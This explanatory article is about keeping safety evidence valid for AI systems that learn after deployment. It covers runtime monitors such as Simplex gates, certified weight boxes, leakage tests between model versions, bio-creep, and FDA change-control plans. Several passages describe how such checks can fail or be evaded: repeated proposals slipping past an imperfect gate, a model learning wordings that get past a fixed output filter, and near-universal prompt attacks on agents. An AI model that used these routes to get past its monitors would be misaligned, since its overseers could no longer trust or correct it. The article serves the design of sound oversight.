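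Existing output filters can still block clearly harmful text whatever the system has learned, so another objection is that they are enough. But a filter that checks one reply at a time might not detect that an agent has gradually become too generous with refunds, because each refund can look reasonable by itself.

Developers can also test a system after every learning step, as researchers have traditionally done with systems that learn a sequence of well-defined tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. Their argument is convincing for a chatbot with millions of diverging copies, but less so for Cursor's shared coding model, which already goes through tests every five hours, or for an insulin pump that learns one number.

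## Can learning be confined so that the old evidence still holds?

Engineers don't need to predict what the insulin pump will learn, because its update rule keeps the dosing factor within a fixed range. They can confine more complicated systems by checking each action before it happens or by keeping the weights inside a region they have already verified.

### A gate in front of the learning controller

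The computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture checks actions. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers and to update control software safely while a system was running. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The unverified controller can be one that learns.

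Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall. Its verified brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, so from a speed $v$ it needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop. Every half second the learning controller proposes an acceleration. The monitor calculates the distance to the wall $d'$ and the speed $v'$ that would result half a second later, and allows the action only if the robot could still stop:

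$$d' \ge \frac{v'^2}{4}.$$

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses the same kind of rule, switching when an action would lead within one time step to a state that the safe controller might not recover from. In this example, the learning controller twice proposes to speed up by 2 metres per second squared:

| Distance to wall | Speed | Half a second later | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
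| 10 m | 4 m/s | 7.75 m left, 6.25 m needed to stop | Allow |
| 7.75 m | 5 m/s | 5 m left, 9 m needed to stop | Refuse and brake |

The robot then brakes from 5 metres per second and stops 1.5 metres from the wall.

The monitor keeps the robot from hitting the wall whatever the controller has learned. The robot starts with enough room to stop, and the monitor allows only actions that leave enough room. During braking, the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount, so the robot's ability to stop in time is an invariant. Unlike the proofs for adaptive flight controllers, the proof of this invariant needs no equation for the learning. Earlier tests of the brakes, sensors and monitor stay valid after every update, but tests of how well the robot delivers parcels do not.

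In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) let a real four-legged robot keep learning after it had been trained in a simulator. When the robot neared the edge of its safe region, a backup controller based on a physics model took over for at least ten steps, and its actions replaced the learner's unsafe ones in the training data. The robot stayed within its limits in the runs the team shows, while versions without the backup controller did not. After 20 runs of 15 seconds each, the team switched the backup controller off and the learner still behaved safely. That is only five minutes of learning, so the case for long-term safety depends mainly on the paper's proof.

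Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SafeAdapt* that a gate that overrides unsafe actions may also hide that the learner has forgotten how to behave safely. If the warehouse robot forgot to slow down near walls, it would still stop in time, but the monitor would have to intervene more often, so operators should count the interventions.

### What the guarantee assumes

The robot in the example has 1.5 metres to spare, and any of three faults could use that up. If the distance sensor reads 2 metres too long, the robot hits the wall. If a wet floor reduces its braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 8.3 metres to stop and has only 7.75. If the switch to the safe controller takes 0.4 seconds, the robot travels another 2 metres before it starts braking.

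Cao and colleagues avoid most of the delay by running both controllers all the time, so a safe action is always ready. Their proof assumes a limit on how far the real robot departs from the physics model, and it covers differences such as the wet floor only within that limit.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a safety guarantee really is independent of the learner. The learner must have no way to act except through the gate, and the fallback must have its own proof of safety. The gate must also be reliable for all the actions it would permit at that moment, not just for each action separately. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and a planner that meets a refusal simply proposes something else. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals gets through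 is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The braking rule avoids this problem because it applies the same formula to the same measurements for every proposal. If the measurements are right, no number of retries will get an unsafe action accepted.

Under these conditions, the chance of an accident is at most

$$\sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the gate would permit something unsafe at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the chance that the proof behind the fallback fails. The bound still holds if someone replaces the learner halfway through, even with one designed to cause an accident. But the errors add up. With two decisions a second and an error chance of one in a million each time, an eight-hour shift has 57,600 decisions and a bound of about 5.8%.

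The gate also limits performance. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a Simplex system can give the learner only as much freedom as the safe controller's certified region allows. If the engineers could certify only half the braking strength, the robot would need 8 metres instead of 4 to stop from 4 metres per second, and the monitor would intervene much earlier. Jäger and colleagues propose calculating the safe region for the current conditions and choosing between several safe controllers.

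### Where such monitors may not work

For adaptive flight control, Rushby prefers a Simplex system in which learning is limited to fine adjustments. Its safe controllers would not have to perform well, so engineers could certify fewer and cruder ones. Damage to the aircraft is a harder case because the conventional controller may no longer be able to fly it, and the adaptive controller would then have to take over without a fallback. Rushby considers an automatic switch to the adaptive controller "impossible to certify" and expects that pilots would never use a manual one.

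The braking robot has an easier problem, since standing still is usually safe in a warehouse. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

AVSI, an aerospace research group whose members include Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, asked directly: "What are the conditions when a simplex architecture cannot work?" Its final report, *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), concludes that such monitors could keep a system adequately safe if they detect and stop dangerous behaviour quickly enough. It also describes several cases where this is difficult:

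- The learning system may do something that no conventional system can, so there is nothing to fall back on.
- A faulty sensor may mislead the monitor.
- Several monitors may raise alarms at once and call for conflicting actions.
- Engineers may be unable to state the safety property in a form that a monitor can check.

An image classifier illustrates the last difficulty, because a monitor can't tell from one picture whether the classifier is right 93% of the time. But if the classifier is part of an autopilot, a monitor can check whether the aircraft keeps a safe distance from other objects. Redman and colleagues note that this would not verify the learning, but would only show that it was not causing harm. Despite their interest in monitors, they recommend against systems that keep learning in service.

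Standards have since begun to cover the combination. The ASTM (2021) standard on run-time assurance, the general name for such monitoring, has an appendix on adaptive neural-network flight control for an unmanned aircraft.

### A safe region for the weights

The second kind of confinement restricts the learned state. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region of possible weights in which every setting meets a requirement. They call it a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region $T$ that contains the current weights $\theta$ and satisfies

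$$\mathbb{E}\,[\phi(\theta', x, y)] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Here $\phi$ scores how badly a model with weights $\theta'$ handles an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, and $\delta$ is the highest average score the developer will accept. If $\phi$ counts errors and $\delta$ is 0.1, every model in the region is right at least 90% of the time.

In practice the region is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a filter scores replies by adding two features, each multiplied by a weight, and blocks any reply that scores above 1. The weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and a harmful test reply has features 2 and 1, so it scores 1.5. Now let the first weight vary between 0.45 and 0.75 and the second between 0.15 and 0.45. The lowest possible score is

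$$2 \times 0.45 + 1 \times 0.15 = 1.05,$$

so every filter in the box blocks the reply.

If an update would change the weights to 0.2 and 0.4, the score would drop to 0.8 and the reply would get through. The method therefore moves any weight outside the box back to its nearest limit, giving weights of 0.45 and 0.4 and a score of 1.3. This step, called projection, works with any training method and any data. The guarantee exists before the update, so nobody has to test the requirement again afterwards.

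A box would also have restrained the lopsided model described earlier, whose output jumped from 1 to about −4 after one update. If its first weight must stay between 9 and 11 and its second between −0.2 and 0.2, the output can't fall below −2.2, which is above the forbidden level of −3.

For a neural network, the method passes ranges of numbers through the layers instead of single numbers, to find the worst output that any weights in the box could produce. It then makes the box as large as possible while keeping the worst case acceptable. Because the developer has only a sample of inputs, the error limit on that sample must be stricter than the overall target. To certify 90% accuracy with 95% confidence from 1,000 fresh examples, the worst-case error on those examples must be at most about 6.1%, not 10%.

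When a model learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and later updates must stay where all the boxes overlap. If the first task allows a weight between 0.45 and 0.75 and the second allows 0.6 to 0.9, only 0.6 to 0.75 remains. Each new task can reduce the room for learning but cannot increase it unless the developer has kept old data and can calculate a new box.

### How much learning the box prevents

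The networks that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified are small, or are small parts of large ones. One recognises handwritten digits and has two convolutional layers with eight channels each, followed by one dense layer. For colour photographs, they used the larger ResNet18 but updated only its final part after the first task. For hate speech, they trained one linear layer on top of frozen text representations from OpenAI and other companies. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original hate-speech data while the layer learned from five other datasets, although accuracy on the new data sometimes suffered slightly.

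The loss was much larger in one experiment with digits. With a box chosen only for its size, the network reached 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used some data from that task to decide which weights needed room to change, accuracy rose to 73%. This requires the developer to know roughly what the system will have to learn.

The box may also exclude safe updates. Weights of 0.3 and 0.5 would give the harmful reply a score of 1.1, so the filter would still block it, but projection would change the first weight anyway. This problem is worse in deeper networks because the calculated ranges widen at every layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of deep networks may become practically frozen. Their method works in principle with any model, but they have not shown a useful guarantee for all the weights of a large language model.

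Anisimov and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that navigate small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Given a complete list of the dangerous moves, they calculate a box in which the agent never chooses one. The agent can then learn a new task within that box and remain provably safe on the old one. A common alternative, which only penalises changes to important weights, let the agent forget its safe behaviour, since a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. But the proof doesn't cover a new lake with holes in different places, because the old list doesn't include them.

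### Learning without changing the released file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, also keep every weight in a box, but they do so to store new knowledge in the precision that compression discards. Developers often compress language models by storing each weight as a 4-bit code, which can take 16 values, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. This rounds each weight to the nearest available value and discards its exact position.

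Suppose the available values include 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the file stores a weight as 0.3. Everything between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so the model can learn by moving the weight to 0.33 and rounding will still return the stored value. The training formula limits the correction it adds to the weight, so no amount of training can push the weight outside that range.

Liu and colleagues prove that rounding the updated weights returns exactly the released codes, provided that the scales stay fixed and the computer stores the weights precisely enough. A user can also remove the update and recover the original model. However, the updated model computes a different function, and Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that the released model's safety tests apply to it.

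One failed training run made the model useless even though the file was intact. After the researchers moved the weights back into their boxes, every weight still rounded to the released code, but the model's perplexity was about 2.1 million. The ordinary compressed model scored about 11 on one kind of text and 29 on another.

The paper measures only how well the model learns and remembers. Across several released models, the method stored 83–99% of a set of new facts. In two runs, an 8-billion-parameter model learned six tasks in sequence and kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task. But the share of a new task that it learned fell from 76% to 38% in one run and from 82% to 45% in the other. These runs also included two steps that rounded the weights again to regain room, and each such step creates a new file. In two other long runs without these steps, one weight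 out of 1.4 billion left its box at the sixth update.

For a safety case, the main benefit is being able to restore the tested model exactly, which a copy of the old weights would also allow. In all 16 runs where training had not failed and the researchers could make the comparison, updates inside the boxes caused less forgetting than the same updates outside them. That is useful, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next update.

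### What the specification leaves out

The main objection to confinement is that a guarantee covers only the property and inputs that someone specified. Suppose the two-weight filter receives a second harmful reply, which nobody included in the tests, with feature values of 1 and 2. The original filter gives it a score of 1.2 and blocks it. With weights of 0.45 and 0.15, which are inside the certified box, the score is only 0.75 and the filter lets the reply through, even though the certified behaviour still holds.

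A requirement on average accuracy can also miss dangerous changes. A model that must be right 90% of the time could still meet that requirement if learning moved all its errors into the most dangerous category. Developers can reduce this risk by setting a separate requirement for each category, but only for categories they have thought of. Simplex has the same limitation, since a robot that it keeps from hitting walls might still block a fire exit if developers hadn't thought to rule that out.

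Gaps in a specification also matter for frozen systems. But a frozen filter would keep blocking the second reply even though nobody had tested that case, whereas learning can remove any good behaviour that the specification doesn't protect.

### Why free-form language is harder to confine

For the warehouse robot, two numbers determine whether an action is safe. No comparable measurement exists for a chatbot's reply, because the harm depends on what the reply means, who reads it and what that person already knows. Instructions for handling a pesticide, for example, may help a farmer or a poisoner.

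Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies when a gate can't tell two situations apart. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable chance of permitting something unsafe, and let $\delta$ measure how different the two situations look to the gate, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinguishable. The chance that the gate permits the useful action when it is safe is then at most

$$\alpha + \delta.$$

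The theorem concerns controllers, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If the farmer and the poisoner send identical messages, a gate that helps the poisoner at most 1% of the time can help the farmer at most 1% of the time. If other information makes $\delta$ equal to 0.3, the limit for the farmer rises to 31%.

A chatbot can fall back on refusing, but refusal isn't always safe. For example, someone who has been shot needs to be told to call an ambulance. Users can also rephrase a request after a refusal, which gives an imperfect filter many chances to fail.

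Agents are easier to confine when their actions have measurable effects. A monitor could limit a customer-service agent to $1,000 in refunds a day. The limit would cap the loss even if the agent had learned to be too generous, but it would not ensure that the right customers got the money. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, puts a rules engine between its learned agents and validated tools such as solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms. This design suits tasks where a conventional program can produce a reliable answer, which is seldom true of an open conversation.

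### Separating fixed parts from learning parts

Barez proposes keeping safety components separate from the parts that learn. Earlier tests of the safety components would then remain valid, but whether the whole system stays safe would depend on how the parts are connected.

The learner that Cao and colleagues tested adds a learned correction to the output of a fixed formula. Suppose the warehouse robot worked this way, with the fixed part braking at 2 metres per second squared and the correction limited to 0.5 in either direction. The robot would always brake at 1.5 or more, and engineers could allow for the longer stopping distance. If the correction could reach 3, the robot might speed up when the fixed part called for braking. Tests of the fixed part would then no longer show that the robot could stop, even though that part would be just as reliable as before.

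A fixed filter on a language model's output can become less effective as the model learns. Suppose the filter caught 99% of the original model's harmful replies in a test. If the model learns to write differently, or learns from feedback that replies worded in a certain way get through, the filter may catch far fewer. The braking rule avoids this problem because it covers every acceleration the learner could propose, while the filter was tested only on a sample of what one version of the model wrote. To keep relying on the 99% figure, the developer would have to test the filter again on the current model's replies.

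## Can new evidence replace the old as fast as the system changes?

Retesting a filter after every update takes time, and someone usually has to judge whether each decision was right. Measuring how often the old and new versions disagree takes less work, but a useful update is supposed to change some decisions. If a developer teaches a model medicine, many changed answers to medical questions may only mean that the training worked.

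### Declaring in advance what an update may change

Usama and Qadir separate the changes a developer wants from all the others. Before training, the developer describes the inputs that the update may affect, such as medical questions. The developer also publishes a hash of this description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. This region of inputs is the declared change envelope. After training, the developer runs both versions on the same traffic, and every changed decision outside the envelope counts as leakage:

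$$\lambda = \Pr(\text{decisions differ} \mid \text{input outside the envelope}).$$

The developer has to commit to the envelope before seeing the changes, because otherwise they could draw it around those changes and report zero leakage. An envelope that covered every input would also have zero leakage, so the developer must state what share of traffic the envelope covers.

Measuring leakage requires no labels because it only compares the old model's answers with the new one's. Suppose a medical update changes the model's answer to a legal question from option B to option C. Improvements outside the envelope also count as leakage, so the update has leaked even if C is correct. To find out whether the medical answers got better, the developer still needs an ordinary test with known answers.

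One of the updates in the study taught a model to file science and technology news under business. News classification made up 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Even with no leakage, the overall disagreement rate would have been

$$0.089 \times 0.237 \approx 2.1\%.$$

A developer who accepted at most 2% disagreement overall would have had to reject even a perfectly contained version of this update.

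### Why a test that can stop early needs more data

Suppose a developer wants to show that leakage is at most 5%. If it were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no changed decisions in 59 random inputs outside the envelope would be $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. Finding no changes in 59 inputs is therefore enough for 95% confidence, provided the developer fixed the sample size in advance.

Most developers would rather check results as they come in and stop when the evidence looks good enough, but each check gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a developer approves an update if the first 59 inputs show no changes, and after one change continues to 93 inputs, where the ordinary calculation allows one. An update with 5% leakage has a 7.5% chance of passing one of the two checks. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, recalculating an ordinary 95% bound after every five inputs led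 to wrong approval of 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2% limit.

Their tests avoid this problem, and a bet shows how. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that leakage is below 5%. Each unchanged decision multiplies the stake by 1/0.95, and one changed decision loses everything. If leakage is exactly 5%, the game is fair, because the average result of betting $1 is

$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{0.95} + 0.05 \times 0 = 1.$$

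In a fair game, a gambler who can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The developer can therefore check the stake after every input and approve the update as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of approving one at the limit.

This bet also reaches $20 after 59 unchanged decisions, but a single change ends it, and real updates usually leak a little. The practical tests therefore divide the dollar among several bets, some of which survive occasional changes. One test puts half the money on zero leakage and the rest on nine rates between zero and the limit. It needs 68 unchanged decisions. The other spreads the money evenly over all possible rates, so the developer doesn't have to choose a limit in advance. It needs 158 unchanged decisions, nearly three times as many as the fixed test.

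If the update leaks, the tests need more inputs. With a limit of 2% and true leakage of 1%, the first test typically needed 1,070 and the second 2,340.

### How far real updates reach

Usama and Qadir measured leakage in models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. Many of the updates used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Only about 7–36% of the decisions that the domain and policy updates changed were within the declared scope. None of the ordinary LoRA updates passed the test at 5%.

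The news-filing update shows how leakage can arise. In the training questions, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C, and the model partly learned to prefer the letter C. More than 80% of its changed decisions outside news classification moved to C, even though those questions had nothing to do with business. Shuffling the options during training lowered one model's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which was still too high to pass.

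Anchoring worked better. During training, the developer also gives the model unlabelled questions from outside the envelope and penalises it for departing from the old version's answers. Leakage in two of the models was:

| Update | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5 7B, anchored | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
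| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News filing | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

All six updates passed the 5% test after 200 to 1,750 inputs when each used its best anchoring strength. The news-filing updates kept their full effect, but Qwen lost part of a small gain in medicine. The anchoring questions had to match the format of the traffic the developer wanted to protect, and anchoring on ordinary chat text barely helped.

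Anchoring works because an update can change a decision only if it shifts the answer probabilities far enough. KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones. If the old model's two leading options are $g$ apart in probability, the divergence must be at least $g^2/2$ for the decision to change, which is 0.045 for options at 60% and 30%. Developers can use this condition to screen updates before testing them. It gave a leakage limit below 10% on stored traffic for 99 updates, and 93 of those leaked less than 5%.

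Open-ended chat couldn't pass a 5% test because even an unchanged model would fail it. When the researchers reran the unchanged models with a different batch size (the number of requests processed together), the substance of 21% of Qwen's replies and 11% of Llama's changed, because tiny numerical differences grow over a long reply. Refusals are easier to compare because each is a yes-or-no decision. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical update changed 1.4–2.1% of refusal decisions, while rerunning the old model changed 0.3–1.0%.

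A low average can also hide heavy damage in one area. One anchored update that edited 400 facts leaked only 5.3% overall in Qwen but changed about 90% of the answers to closely related questions about other subjects. A developer who wants to protect refusals should therefore test them separately.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject of each update, and they did not study reinforcement learning from deployment feedback. When a system learns from its users, the developer may not know in advance what the next update will affect. The developer could still use an envelope as a standing restriction, for example by allowing updates to change code suggestions but rejecting any that change too many refusals.

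### Small errors that add up

Each certificate covers a single update, so the permitted leakage adds up across updates, just as the disagreement rate does. If each update may leak up to 5%, then after ten updates the certificates guarantee only that at most 50% of traffic has a changed decision outside the declared envelopes, and after 20 they guarantee nothing.

Actual drift can be much smaller than this limit. Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates in a row to Qwen. By the end, 4.3% of traffic had a changed decision outside all the envelopes, while the four certificates' combined limit was 12.0%. Comparing the last version directly with the first gave a limit of 5.2%. Without anchoring, drift reached 19.0%.

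The risk of a wrong certificate also adds up. If ten bad updates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the researchers make each test stricter than the last, allowing an error risk of about 3% for the first update, 0.8% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. This requires little extra data. The tenth update would need about 270 unchanged decisions instead of 158.

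### Bio-creep

Quality can decline in small steps even when every update passes a test against the right answers. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A new drug can be approved if it is almost as good as the current one, and the next drug then only has to be almost as good as the new one. After several rounds, the approved drug may be much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

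Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next did the reverse. Compared with its predecessor, every update was acceptable. After two of them, however, both measures were 1.25 points lower. The team compared several approval rules over 200 rounds:

| Approval rule | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Approve no updates | 78.8% | 78.7% |
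| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each update only with the original looks just as safe here, but it did badly in a second simulation, where the software first improved and then alternately got worse and better. That rule lets the software lose most of its earlier gain. Both measures ended at 74.9%, compared with 79.9% under the rule that compares each update with every approved version.

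The stricter rule assumes that the patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, the rule approved harmful updates, and the updated software averaged about 69% on both measures, compared with about 71% for the original. Feng and colleagues found that no automatic rule of this kind can control errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

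A product that learns quickly has more opportunities for bio-creep. If a company compared each checkpoint only with the last one, it would probably miss a loss of 0.01 percentage points. If that loss recurred at each of the roughly 1,750 updates a year on Cursor's cycle, the total would be 17.5 points.

### Safety cases updated in operation

Even if an updated system passes every test, the rest of its safety case may no longer hold, because its surroundings may have changed too. Several research groups therefore want to connect the safety case to measurements from the system in use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how this might work for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position. The safety target is that an aircraft leaves the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations.

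Such accidents are too rare to count, so operators also measure how often the barriers against them fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line once in 1,000 operations and that emergency braking then fails once in 1,000 times. The risk of an accident in any one operation is one in a million. If the aircraft begins to stray once in 200 operations, the risk becomes five times higher. After 10,000 operations, the operator would expect about 50 deviations instead of 10 but only 0.05 accidents, so someone who counted only accidents would probably not notice the change.

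Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins "practical drift." It can begin with a reasonable decision, such as leaving the neural network in control for longer in good weather to free the runway sooner. When no accident follows, the decision looks right. So far they have only a preliminary implementation in their safety-case software.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes what should happen to a claim when a monitor raises an alarm. Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot must slow down above one radiation level and stop above a higher one, so its safety case depends partly on assumptions about its sensors. Each monitor checks an assumption and has an identification number that links it to the claim that depends on that assumption.

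If the assumption fails, the software marks the claim as "reopened" and attaches the record of what happened. A second kind of monitor reopens a claim when confidence in it drops below a set level, such as 0.95. An impact analysis then sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. The developer decides which claims to repair first, based on their importance and the cost of new evidence. A repair may need a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. Once the new evidence is in place, the claim closes again under a new version number.

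This spares the developer from redoing the whole safety case. But a reopened claim may stay open for weeks while people gather evidence, and someone has to decide whether the robot may keep working in the meantime. The team has built only the design stage, in which software rewrites parts of the safety argument when formal verification results change. The monitoring and repair stages are still only proposed.

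A US Navy team tested monitoring and retraining together in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023). The team wants to track aircraft on the decks of ships, but it tested its system on images of handwritten digits that were rotated further over time. The classifier was first trained on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees. When the images changed slowly, retraining kept it accurate well beyond that range, and the monitor raised an alarm for versions of the classifier that had not kept up. When the images changed quickly, retraining made little difference.

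The monitor can't measure accuracy in operation, because nobody supplies the right answers. It uses the classifier's confidence instead, which was correlated with accuracy in the experiments, but it could miss a classifier that is wrong with high confidence. The team deferred the parts of the system that would predict failures and certify future behaviour. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose written contracts that state the assumptions behind each learned component and what it should deliver, with a new version whenever the model or its surroundings change. They still list certification over a system's lifetime as an open research challenge.

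### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It recommended that developers keep searching for weaknesses and updating their defences instead of securing a system once.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) bases its proof on a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any number $n$, only finitely many programs are at most $n$ bits long, and each prints at most one prompt, so some of the prompts that a policy forbids can be printed only by longer programs. If a checker could prove this about a particular prompt, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the prompt. Storing $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for a large enough $n$ this program would be shorter than $n$ bits. It would then print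 a prompt that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. For such an $n$, the checker can therefore never prove this about any prompt, even when it is true.

However, the theorem doesn't establish that some harmful prompt will always get past a filter. The unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could print it. A filter that blocks every prompt would be useless, but no harmful prompt would get past it. Experience supports the claim better than the theorem does, and Vassilev cites research in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

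The proof doesn't address learning either, because it has no update rule and applies equally to frozen and adaptive systems. Both can still benefit from NIST's advice to employ red teams to find new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. But every change to the guardrails needs testing, since a new rule may block legitimate requests or interfere with an existing one.

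*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) represents self-modification as a computable step from one program to the next, and argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether such steps preserve safety. This rules out a single method that works for every system, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular system stays safe. For the insulin pump, a short proof is enough to show that the dosing factor stays in its range.

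### Where testing cannot keep up

Testing can keep pace with changes most easily when everyone uses the same system, its decisions are easy to compare, and traffic is heavy. Cursor's Tab model handled 400 million requests a day, or more than 4,000 a second, so its developers could collect 158 comparisons almost immediately.

Replacing old evidence is much harder when each user's copy learns separately. If a test needs 158 inputs, someone who sends 20 requests a day takes about eight days to supply them. A copy that updates daily will have changed several times before the first test is complete. The developer could test every copy on the same stored questions, but these might not resemble what each user asks. Testing a random sample of copies would show how common bad ones are, but not who has them. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*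 observes that most ethical discussion of adaptive medical systems has concerned how regulators should handle a product that changes over time. Copies that learn separately also differ from one another at any one time, so two hospitals could buy the same product and get different error rates.

Rare failures are hard to rule out quickly, even for a shared system. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in a million is dangerous, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. Tab's traffic would supply that many in 11 minutes, but someone would have to check them all for failures. A warehouse robot would have to make three million trips between updates to supply the same evidence.

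Label-free comparison can't fill this gap. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, rerunning an unchanged model altered 0.4–1.2% of its multiple-choice decisions. Their tests therefore can't certify leakage much below 1%, which is far above a limit of one in a million.

Sometimes a system changes before the outcomes needed to check its predictions are known. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developer was comparing its predictions with diagnoses made over the following 30 months. If the software changed every month, the developer would have released 30 more versions before the results for the first were complete. Doctors may also act on the predictions and so change the outcomes the developer is waiting for.

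Finally, a system can learn from the tests. Pausing its learning during a test prevents this, but the results can still influence the system if developers use them to choose which update to release. If 20 bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Usama and Qadir therefore make their test stricter when there are several candidates, and require fresh traffic or a much stricter test once earlier results have influenced which version the developer released. New unlabelled traffic arrives every day, but experts have to write new safety questions. If each update needed 59 new questions, a set of 1,000 would last 16 updates, or just over three days on Cursor's cycle.

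## What do regulators and developers require of systems that will change?

How often a developer must produce new evidence depends partly on who has to accept it. In the United States, medical device makers can get some changes approved in advance, and the European Union has a similar rule for high-risk AI. Aviation authorities are starting with models that don't learn in service. Developers of general-purpose models largely decide for themselves when a changed model needs new tests.

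### Plans for changing medical devices

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A manufacturer that retrained its software every month would have to apply repeatedly. Congress therefore changed the law in 2022 so that an application can include a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

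The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts for such a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable. An authorised plan has more force, because the manufacturer can avoid a new application only by following the plan.

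The cancer-screening software described earlier shows how the parts work together, again with invented numbers. It found 950 of 1,000 cancers in images from one type of X-ray machine, and its manufacturer now wants it to work with a second type. The first part of the plan describes this change. In the second part, the manufacturer commits to testing each new version on 1,000 fresh images of cancer from each machine. The lower end of the 95% confidence range for the detection rate must be above 93% on both machines, and false alarms have a similar limit. The third part identifies the main danger, that training on the new images could make the software worse on the old machine.

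Suppose the manufacturer trains a version and tests it, then adds more images from the old machine to the training data and tries again:

| Version | Cancers found, old machine | Cancers found, new machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 940 (lower end 92.5%) | 955 (lower end 94.2%) | Rejected |
| Second attempt | 951 (lower end 93.8%) | 952 (lower end 93.9%) | Released |

The manufacturer can release the second version without asking the FDA. If the manufacturer later wants the software to predict who will develop cancer within five years, it has to apply again, because the plan does not cover that purpose.

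Plans are meant for changes that would otherwise need the regulator's permission, so minor bug fixes don't belong in them. Other countries may adopt the same approach. A draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, proposes a plan with the same three parts (IMDRF, 2025).

The FDA's recommendations cover both automatic changes and changes that people install. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state which kind they plan, and whether every copy will change the same way or adapt to its own hospital or patient. The screening software could not run the test in the example by itself, because someone has to establish which images show cancer. A plan could more easily cover an insulin pump that learns one dosing factor. It could state the factor's permitted range, and the FDA could review both the proof that the factor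 stays within that range and the evidence that doses calculated within it are safe.

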